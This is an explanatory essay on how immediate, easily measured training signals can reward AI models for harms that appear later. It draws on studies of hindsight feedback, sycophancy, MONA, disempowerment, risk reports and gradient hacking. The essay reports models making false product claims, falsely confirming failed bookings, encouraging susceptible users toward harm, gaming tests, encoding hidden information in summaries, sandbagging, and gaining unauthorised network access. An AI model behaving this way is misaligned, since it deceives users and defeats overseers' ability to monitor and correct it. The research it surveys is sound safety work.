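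Christiano expected people to notice and fix failing proxies for a while. As AI systems grew more complex, though, he thought the fixes would also depend on trial and error, again guided by something easy to measure. He still thought people would more likely than not avoid a catastrophe.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* argues that people usually apply a new method too widely, notice the silly results and stop. George Dantzig, who invented a fast method for solving optimisation problems in the 1940s, used an early computer to plan his diet. Its first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he ruled out vinegar, the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day, and after a few more rounds he settled for a common-sense diet. The critique also found little sign of Christiano's scenario by the end of the 2010s, although machine learning was already in wide use. It also questions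 why ease of measurement should matter more than other factors, such as the amount of data. A country's economic output is easy to measure, but even a long record has only a few hundred data points.

Dantzig's story is reassuring only about mistakes that people can see in advance. He could tell that the plan was bad without drinking the vinegar, but a diet that damaged his heart over 30 years would have looked fine to him. Delay also reduces the amount of data, since an outcome that takes ten years to observe will supply few examples to learn from.

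Noticing the problem may not be enough to fix it either. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, gives the example of a police department with a biased crime-prediction program. A chief who stopped using the program might report more crime and lose the job. The researcher Rohin Shah replied that it isn't obvious people would, on reflection, prefer more crime and only human bias to keeping the program. Such disagreements are harder to settle while the long-term effects are unknown.

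### When the signals arrive

The table gives typical delays for the main training signals and for the ratings users give in a finished product, which developers can also train on.

| Signal | When it arrives | Later consequences it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word loss | At once | What readers do with the text |
| Comparison by a person | Minutes, after reading the answers | Whether the advice worked and the facts held up |
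| Comparison by another AI model | Seconds | The same, plus errors that the judging model tends to overlook |
| Automatic check | Seconds to hours | Faults the tests don't cover, and the cost of maintaining the code |
| User's rating | End of the conversation | Regret, lost skills and dependence |

A reward model scores an answer almost instantly, although developers may spend weeks collecting the human comparisons used to train it. Each comparison reflects only what the rater knew at the time, so the long collection period doesn't help the model account for later consequences. Replacing the raters with an AI judge doesn't help either, and Wang and colleagues point out that the judge's blind spots then become part of the training signal.

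### Rating advice before and after the outcome

The most direct test of late feedback comes from Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They trained chatbots to advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each task, the user chose one of three options or none. The chatbot saw a table of each option's price and eight features, with some entries missing. The user couldn't see the features and had to ask the chatbot about them.

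A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user. It talked to the chatbot, made a decision, and judged which of two conversations was better. In one version it judged immediately, and in the other it first received a simulated outcome, such as whether the television it had bought had the resolution it needed. The team collected 11,000 comparisons for each task and trained on 10,000 of them.

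The team scored true utility by what the user ended up with. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8.

Training a shopping chatbot on immediate judgements steadily raised its satisfaction ratings but pushed true utility below zero. Training on judgements made after the outcome raised both. In one example, a customer wanted an 8K television, and none of the three televisions had that resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate judgements claimed that two of them did, while the one trained on later judgements said that none did. Immediate judgements also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility in the restaurant and course tasks.

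Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people for ten shopping scenarios and gave half of them one kind of chatbot and half the other. Participants chose their questions from a short menu, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
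|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (from buyers' choice to keep or return the product) | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first ratings would have found the chatbots equally good.

Liang and colleagues explain this by comparing two averages. In simplified form, they are

foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

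hindsight value = Σ P(s) × U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, and U(s) is how well the user's decision turns out in that state. After the conversation, the user believes s has probability b(s), while a separate simulator gives it probability P(s). A chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing what the user believes, but it can't change the simulator's probabilities.

Suppose a television is worth 1 to the user if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't, and the true chance of 8K is 20%. If the chatbot persuades the user that the chance is 90%, the foresight value of buying is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. If the simulator is accurate, the hindsight value is 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6, so training discourages the sale.

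The simulator can be somewhat wrong and still discourage the lie. If it put the chance at 40%, buying would be worth −0.2, still worse than buying nothing. But if it put the chance at 60%, buying would be worth +0.2, and training would reward the chatbot for talking people into a bad purchase. A simulated outcome is another proxy, and it helps only if the simulator is right about what matters. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

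Training with hindsight also helped outside the shopping task. On TrustLLM, a set of tests for trustworthiness, the original Llama-3-8B model averaged 0.44 on resisting false statements. It averaged 0.43 after training on immediate judgements in the shopping task and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

These results are good evidence that immediate ratings can reward bad advice, but weaker evidence about delay. A rater with the chatbot's table could have caught the false claim about the television immediately, so the harm was hidden as well as late. The people in the study also learned the outcome soon after buying. Advice about a drug or a career would be a harder test, because nobody has a table with the right answer.

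### Asking users again later

Real users can also report how advice turned out. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation, then to rate it again when a related email appears, such as one about a hotel booking. In a two-week trial, the extension recorded 182 conversations by eight people, who rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. They changed their trust rating for 40 of the 71, lowering it for 32. One participant, relying on ChatGPT, had told colleagues about a workplace policy and then learned from one of them that it no longer existed.

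The fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but the team tested five kinds of rating. If those were independent and nothing had really changed, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 would be about 23%. The trial also had no comparison group, so being asked twice may have made people more critical. One participant said the repeated surveys had made her more aware of the chatbot's habit of affirming whatever she wrote. The trial does show that researchers can collect such ratings from people in their ordinary work, though nobody has yet trained a model on them.

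*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls on developers to go further by keeping records of conversations over long periods, measuring how users change, and developing training methods that use those measures. It cites experiments that followed users for three to twelve weeks to study loneliness, dependence and the effects of flattery, but using such measurements in training remains a proposal.

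The proposal includes estimating a person's state of mind from what they write, since few people will fill in questionnaires for years. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such estimates are only weak approximations. A model trained on them might also learn to change how users write without changing how they feel, for instance by steering them away from talking about loneliness.

### Practice scores and exam scores

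A school experiment shows how much a short-term score can differ from a later one. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports on a study of nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment ran in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute maths sessions. Some pupils practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others had GPT Tutor, which used teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. A third group had only books and notes.

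The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. When pupils later worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. GPT Tutor largely avoided this loss. Bastani and colleagues think pupils got answers from GPT Base instead of learning the method.

Practice scores correctly ranked the tutor with hints above ordinary ChatGPT, but they also ranked ordinary ChatGPT above no AI, even though pupils without AI learned more. The exam came later than the practice, and pupils took it without AI. The missing help may have mattered more than the delay. If so, a school could detect the problem early by giving a short test without AI during the practice period. Finding out whether the loss lasts for years would take much longer.

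### Twice the code and no more reversals

Software companies face a similar question when AI writes their code, because new code can pass its tests today and still be hard to change next year. The strongest evidence against a rapid drop in quality comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company over 28 months. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests (proposed code changes) that each engineer completed.

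The number of changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues estimate that developers' own use of AI raised their output about 1.5-fold, but they say the exact size of the effect is uncertain because nobody assigned the tools at random. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature within two weeks of an AI-written change.

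This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But a team reverses a change only after someone notices a fault and decides to undo the change rather than repair it, so slowly growing complexity may never lead to a reversal. He and colleagues say that their measures do not cover defects, service failures or how easy the code is to maintain.

The share of changes that are reversed can also stay constant while quality falls. Suppose 4% of changes have serious faults and the team notices and reverses half of them, so it reverses 2% of all changes. If 5% have serious faults but the team catches only 40% of them, it still reverses 2%. He and colleagues didn't observe how many faults went unnoticed, but they found that people were looking less closely. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell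 from about 39% to 21%. Automated review replaced much of this work.

Other companies show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes, and 46% as many on other changes, as they had written on changes in early 2024. Some of the missing comments may have been about trivial matters that software now catches, so the decline doesn't prove that more faults get through.

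Studies disagree about whether AI coding tools make code harder to maintain. He et al. cite earlier work that found a lasting trade-off between speed and quality from using these tools, and other studies that found more technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later changes harder. They also cite a controlled experiment in which later developers had no more trouble with code written with AI help than with other code. A firm could test its own code by asking developers who didn't write it to add a feature a year later, and comparing how long they take with AI-written and human-written code.

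### What retraining can fix

Unlike public health officials dealing with cigarettes, AI developers can train the same model again with a different signal and compare the results, as Liang's team did. They can also simulate some outcomes before anyone uses the model, and they can often retrain it within weeks of finding a fault. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o overly flattering within days.

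Fast retraining lets a company correct a harm sooner once there is evidence of it, but it doesn't shorten the time the harm takes to appear in people. Suppose a company releases a new version every three months, and heavy use weakens a skill in a way that people notice only after two years. The company will have released eight more versions by the time the first version's effects are clear. If it trained them all on the same signal, all eight may share the fault. The evidence will concern a model that few people still use, so the company could reasonably argue that the newer ones are different. Retraining the model also doesn't restore the skill in people who have already lost it.

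Reward hacking can happen without delayed feedback. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model had learned to cheat on coding tasks from the company's production training, making the tests pass without doing the work. The researchers had chosen tasks they knew to be vulnerable and had told the model about possible tricks, so the study doesn't show how often this happens by default. The tests ran immediately, so faster feedback would have made no difference. The training lacked a check on whether the code did what the task required.

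### Why one method shortens the horizon

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose training models to maximise immediate rewards, although developers could respond to late harms by training them to maximise results further into the future. They are concerned that a model rewarded for distant results may find a plan that earns a high score in a way no human understands well enough to reject.

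Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action by its discounted return, which includes rewards from later steps. Under MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), the model maximises only

r₀ + A

where r₀ is the immediate reward and A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can look far ahead, but the rewards that actually follow don't count towards the action.

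In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned points for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Suppose thorough and easy tests both earn 1 point, and the code that follows earns 0.6 with thorough tests and 1 with easy ones. Without discounting, ordinary training adds the rewards from both steps, so it favours easy tests by 2 to 1.6. MONA trains the test-writing step only on that step's reward, which is 1 either way, so the model gains nothing by making the tests easy. If the overseer adds 0.1 for thoroughness, MONA favours thorough tests by 1.1 to 1, while ordinary training still favours easy ones by 2 to 1.7.

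The actual results followed this pattern. The model trained in the ordinary way scored higher than the MONA model during training but did worse on separate, high-quality tests, even though both received the same rewards at each step.

In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided each one from its summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with concern, then used the tone to decide. The MONA model didn't do this, and scored about as well as possible without knowing the applicant's nationality.

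The hidden code came back when the researchers changed how they calculated approval. They passed each summary to a fixed copy of a decision-making model and rewarded the summary according to the resulting decision, rather than asking an overseer whether it looked useful. The model being trained learned to influence the fixed copy through tone. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not on its observed consequences.

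This conflicts with RLHS, which works by showing the evaluator a consequence. Farquhar and colleagues discuss RLHS and argue that hindsight feedback encourages multi-step hacks. They prefer foresight, with other methods to deal with flattery and similar faults. But MONA prevents only hacks that need several steps. It wouldn't stop a chatbot from falsely telling a customer, in a single reply, that a television has 8K resolution, the kind of fault that hindsight feedback corrected. It also wouldn't stop a model from writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer.

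A drawback of MONA is that the model won't learn a brilliant plan its overseer fails to appreciate, such as the move that baffled experts when the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Farquhar and colleagues propose the method for future systems whose plans people can't reliably judge. They don't recommend it for current systems, because they expect developers to detect and fix reward hacking in those.

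Calls for longer-term feedback are partly compatible with MONA, because later evidence can improve an overseer's judgement without becoming the model's reward. Suppose a company that makes an AI tutor finds that pupils do worse in exams when the tutor gives full answers. It could tell its raters to mark such answers down. Or it could reward the tutor directly for pupils' exam results, but the tutor might then learn to raise the average by discouraging weak pupils from taking the exam. The first approach is probably safer, since raters would have to approve of each step, but Farquhar and colleagues didn't test it. The first approach also becomes more like the second if the company revises its instructions to raters after every round of exams and keeps those that raise results.

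## Hidden and thinly spread harms from AI models

Raters can take late evidence into account only if someone collects it. A company that tunes a chatbot to ratings, engagement or sales sees those figures every day and profits when they rise. Users gain too, as long as people rate good answers highly. Highly rated bad answers harm whoever acts on them, and sometimes that person's family or colleagues. Most of these people lose little and never tell the company.

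Developers are tempted to train on user ratings because they are free, whereas professional raters must be paid, and because pleasing users tends to increase how much they use the product (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*).

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

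The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its pre-launch tests measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the users' reaction, and later called that the wrong decision.

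By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test wouldn't have helped, because it would only have shown more precisely that users liked the new version. OpenAI could correct the fault within days because it was visible in the replies, so nobody had to find out what happened to users afterwards. The change was also sudden. If it had been spread over ten updates, users and testers comparing each version with the last might not have noticed it.

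OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the A/B results look good. That should catch sycophancy if it recurs, but catching a new fault would again depend on testers' impressions.

### Raters who can be fooled

A wrong answer that sounds right is much harder to spot than flattery, which is easy to recognise once someone looks for it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions and write programs, then had people judge the results. Training on an imperfect reward taught the models to persuade people even when their answers were wrong.

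This can look like progress. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, and raters approve 40 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. After training, it still gets 50 right, but raters approve 45 of the right answers and 35 of the wrong ones. Approval has risen from 60% to 80% with no gain in accuracy, and raters now approve 70% of wrong answers instead of 40%.

Wen and colleagues also tried a perfect reward, to see whether the imperfect one was to blame. They rewarded an answer only if it was correct, and a program only if it passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, nothing in the reward had encouraged clear explanations, so people often found the explanations unconvincing and marked themselves as unsure. A developer who chose between models by human ratings might reject the more accurate one. The low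 ratings were partly justified, though, because an answer that nobody can check is less useful.

Those raters judged answers to fixed tasks. Williams and colleagues studied ordinary users, who may vary widely in how they respond to bad advice. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, most of them played by another copy of the same model. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.

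In another setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for simulated users who felt drawn to something harmful, such as taking drugs. Some users' background descriptions suggested they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and these users gave it good ratings when it encouraged the harmful behavior. The rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and to behave properly with everyone else.

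Susceptible users can influence a chatbot's training even if they make up only 2% of users. Suppose that ordinary users give sound advice a thumbs-up 80% of the time and harmful encouragement 20% of the time, while susceptible users give sound advice a thumbs-up 40% of the time and harmful encouragement 90% of the time. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets 79.2% thumbs-up, and one that encourages everyone gets 21.4%. A chatbot that encourages only the susceptible users gets 80.2%, so training favours this behaviour if the model can tell the two groups apart. A tester who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible users.

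Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no increase after this training. Adding ordinary safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another AI model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The users were simulated, and their descriptions made the susceptible ones easy to identify, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often. OpenAI's update five months later supports part of the finding, since a reward based on real users' ratings probably contributed to sycophancy in a product that millions of people used. But the update doesn't show that GPT-4o treated susceptible users differently.

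### A million and a half conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, which makes Claude, looked for conversations that could disempower users, meaning that they could lead users to hold false beliefs, adopt the AI's moral judgements, or act in ways that didn't reflect their own values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so the team mostly measured the potential for such harm.

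To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations instead of people. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the potential for harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a check, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human grader's, though that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

| | Share of conversations | Number in 100 million conversations |
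|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |
| User in a severely vulnerable state | About 0.3% | 300,000 |

In the severe cases, Claude sometimes told users that they really were the target of a conspiracy, or that they were prophets. It rarely invented such claims outright. Usually, users asked for confirmation, got it, and built further on it. The problem was concentrated in certain topics, which the overall averages don't show. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of all use.

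To find out how users felt about such conversations, the team took a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each kind of disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Some of these users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, but most still held the belief and expressed no regret.

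The people who expressed regret had mostly let Claude write personal messages for them. After sending these to partners or relatives, they wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition." Conversations with signs that the user had acted against their own values had ratings well below average. This result is partly circular, because the team counted regret as one of those signs.

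These ratings don't prove that users prefer to be misled. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a franker one. The RLHS shopping experiment did make that kind of comparison, and ratings of the misleading chatbot fell once buyers learned the outcome. Users in Sharma's study may never have learned how things turned out.

The team also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and checked which ones the reward model scored highest. Picking the top-scoring reply barely changed the share of disempowering replies. So training on the reward model would not have removed the problem, though raw thumbs-up ratings might have made it worse.

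Disempowerment was more common among vulnerable users. This could be because Claude had learned to single them out, as the chatbot did in Williams's experiment, or because they asked for more reassurance and Claude treated everyone alike. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by sending Claude the same request with and without signs of vulnerability.

Disempowering patterns also became more common in the rated sample during 2025, with a sharp rise around June. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether this reflects a change in the models, in the users, or only in the kind of user who leaves a rating.

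### Plenty of users, but no record of the outcome

A large chatbot service could detect much rarer harms than a drug trial can. Suppose an update raised the share of conversations in which users adopt a false belief by a tenth, from 0.048% to 0.0528%. By the same sample-size rule as for drugs and other products, a company would need about 3.5 million conversations with each version to detect the change. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would supply both sets in under two hours. The number needed would be somewhat higher in practice, because many conversations come from the same people. A drug trial with 10,000 patients in each group would expect about five cases in each, too few to detect a change of this size.

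The comparison can still work with an unreliable grader, but it's harder. If the grader caught only half of the real cases and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the harmless conversations, the company would need about 150 million conversations with each version, or three days of traffic in all. A grader that responds differently to the two versions is a bigger problem. If the new model's style led it to flag 0.51% of harmless conversations instead of 0.5%, the extra false alarms would outnumber the extra real cases it caught by about four to one. More data wouldn't correct this error, so people would have to check a sample of the grader's decisions by hand.

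Someone also has to decide what to look for. OpenAI could have had people or another model score the replies in its A/B test for sycophancy, but it hadn't made sycophancy one of the test's measures. Harms that happen after the conversation are even harder to detect. A user who loses a job or a friend after taking bad advice may never tell the chatbot, so Sharma and colleagues think their counts of actual harm are probably too low. To measure such harms, a company would have to keep randomly chosen users on each version for months and ask them later, with their consent, how they were doing.

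### Who could look, and who would want to

Only the company can compare millions of conversations with their ratings and with the version of the model that produced them. Outsiders can still test a chatbot by sending it scripted messages from imaginary users and recording its replies, much as the engineers in West Virginia tested Volkswagen's cars by driving them on ordinary roads. This could reveal sycophancy, and even different treatment of susceptible people if the testers thought to imitate them, but not what happened to real users.

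A company has good reason to look for faults that drive users away, as Google did when it studied ad blindness, but much less reason to look for harms that users enjoy, such as the false beliefs in Sharma's study. If it found such a harm, fixing it might lower ratings, and the evidence might help someone sue. The people harmed can't do much to change this. Many don't know that they have been harmed, and some, such as a partner whom a chatbot called manipulative, never used the model. Users may even move to a competitor whose model flatters them more.

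AI companies sometimes disclose such harms despite their commercial interests. Anthropic's researchers published the study of disempowerment, and OpenAI described its mistakes in some detail. But both companies chose what to measure and what to publish.

### When the model itself misbehaves

A model can also do harm by acting in ways its developers never intended, which researchers call misalignment. Developers may suffer much of this harm themselves, so they have a stronger motive to look for it, but it can go unnoticed even when there is a complete record of it.

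Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during tests of hacking ability. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August 2026, while gathering records to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, it realised that the search had missed some transcripts. These included the fourth case, from January, which had gone unnoticed in the company's files for about seven months.

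Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring about this fault, as long as the scan picked out the right transcripts and Claude judged them correctly. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, notes that the company also failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its automated screening for chemical and biological risks.

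Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents the company's overall case for safety and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. It claims that a model is very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. The limitations it lists include that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that misalignment that appears only in certain situations may be harder to find than expected. The chatbot that misled 2% of its users had this kind of misalignment.

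Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined this case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

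Doubt about detection matters because a clean result is weak evidence if the test often misses misaligned models. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and the company's checks find nothing. If the checks would catch 95% of such models, that estimate should fall to about 0.6%, but if they would catch only half, it should still be about 5%.

Some misbehaviour might be too thinly spread to catch in any single transcript. Anthropic's report treats "diffuse sandbagging" as a separate threat, in which a model deliberately does slightly worse work than it could across many tasks. If a model honestly failed at 20% of research tasks and sabotaged enough of the others to bring the total to 21%, an investigator would need about 26,000 tasks from it, and as many from an honest model of equal ability, to detect the difference. Running that many tasks may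 be feasible, but finding an honest model of equal ability is harder, because the investigator would need to know already which model was honest.

METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. Giving a reviewer more access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. METR saw much more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. That is a legitimate reason, but readers have to rely on METR's account of what the evidence showed.

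A more basic problem, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests.

### Looking inside the model

Developers typically monitor an AI model by having another model review its actions and the reasoning it writes out as it plans, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute's tests indicate that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

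Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Lindsey's team at Anthropic works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. It examines activations, the numbers that the network's units produce as they process text. The team used to seek a full account of how models work, but this has proved difficult. In December 2026 it announced that it now concentrates on research that could improve safety within about 18 months. Tools that translate activations into ordinary language look more promising, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them, but the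 team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

Monitors that read a model's activations could reveal some hidden harms. If a chatbot falsely says that a booking went through, it may be lying or mistaken, and only its activations could show which. These monitors would add less for most of the harms in Sharma's study. When a model openly agrees with a user's delusion, the transcript already shows what the model did, but what happened to the user remains unknown.

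A monitor also becomes a proxy once developers train a model to satisfy it. In Williams's experiment, an AI judge removed bad conversations from the training data, and the model sometimes learned to manipulate in ways the judge didn't detect. Developers could keep an interpretability monitor out of training and use it only as a check. But if they discard every version that sets it off and keep trying until one doesn't, they are still selecting by the monitor, only more slowly. The version they keep may be well behaved, or it may misbehave in a way the monitor can't detect.

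## Whether anything is selected for itself inside a neural network

A circuit is a group of units and connections in a neural network that together perform some task. Researchers sometimes describe a network as a population of circuits that compete until one wins. The comparison with cells in a body holds only if some part of the network can persist or grow for a reason other than helping to lower the training loss. A circuit that grows because it lowers the loss doesn't qualify, even if the loss is a poor proxy for what the developers want. The network may then drift from their goal because the proxy is flawed, but no part has gained at the expense of the whole.

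Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, an early AI program, did contain a part that gained this way. It kept a collection of rules of thumb and gave credit to rules that helped create other useful ones. In a comment on Wentworth's *Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020), a reader recalls a rule that inserted its own name as the creator of other useful rules. It could do so because EURISKO assigned credit from a record that its rules could edit.

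### Why gradient descent leaves no private payoff

Gradient descent assigns credit by calculation. If the steps are so small that the weights change smoothly, each weight θ follows

dθ/dt = −∂L/∂θ

where L is the loss of the whole network. The loss then changes at the rate

dL/dt = −Σ (∂L/∂θ)²

with the sum running over all the weights. Every term is a square with a minus sign in front, so no weight's movement can raise the loss. A cheating cell has a growth advantage that doesn't depend on what happens to the body, but the rule for a weight contains no such advantage. If raising a weight by 0.1 would raise the loss by 0.02, gradient descent lowers that weight, however large it has become.

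A unit can still persist without contributing anything. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input falls below a threshold. If a unit outputs zero on every training example, the gradient for its incoming weights is zero, so it doesn't change them. But such a unit doesn't multiply, and many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so an idle unit's weights gradually approach zero.

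Some researchers worry that part of a network might learn to protect itself by influencing its own training, which they call gradient hacking. Suppose a group of weights makes the network answer badly. Gradient descent changes those weights, their connections and the rest of the network simultaneously, each in the direction that reduces the error. The group wouldn't be protected even if its weights were arranged so that the loss would jump if one of them fell by 0.1. The gradient measures only the slope at the current point, so training would lower the weight anyway, the loss would jump, and later steps would repair the damage. The group also couldn't protect itself by raising the loss now in return for lowering it later, because plain gradient descent never makes that trade.

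In real training, however, developers often cap the size of each update, so very large weights can take many steps to change. Progress is slow where the loss is nearly flat, and some operations pass no gradient. Developers can watch for most of these weaknesses, since they know which operations block the gradient and can log which updates hit the cap. Reinforcement learning leaves a larger gap. The model's own answers become its training data, so a behaviour it never tries never receives a score.

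Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out another difference between training and evolution. A human brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution updates the genome once. Death then erases whatever the person learned that culture hasn't passed on. Developers have no reason to copy this arrangement, and they put most of their computing power into one long training run on one network rather than training a new learner for a billion steps and deleting it before each outer update. Pope mentions a training method that used 10 to 40 times as much computing in its inner loop as in its outer one. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner loop and got about the same performance.

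Pope is arguing against a forecast that AI abilities will suddenly jump, as human abilities did, but the point about speed applies here too. Selection among cells is dangerous partly because thousands of cell generations fit into one generation of bodies. Ordinary training has no comparable gap in speed. Long reinforcement learning tasks come a little closer to one, since a model may write tens of thousands of words before one update to its weights. What it works out in that time is lost unless the update or some external memory preserves it.

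*Genes did misalignment first*, by a writer with a doctorate in evolutionary biology, treats neural network training and evolution as analogous and cites conditions under which they are mathematically equivalent. But the equivalence doesn't cover conflict among the genes of one organism, so it can't show whether the parts of a network come into conflict.

### Two paths through a small network

Even without a private payoff, some parts of a network grow faster than others that are just as useful. Take a path that multiplies its input by one weight, a, and then by another, b, so that its overall strength is u = ab. Gradient descent changes a in proportion to b, and b in proportion to a. If the two weights start equal, the strength follows

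du/dt = −2u × dL/du

The factor u means that a path twice as strong grows twice as fast.

Now put two such paths side by side, with strengths u₁ and u₂, and train the network to make their sum equal 1. If the loss is half the squared error, each path grows at the rate

duᵢ/dt = 2uᵢ(1 − u₁ − u₂)

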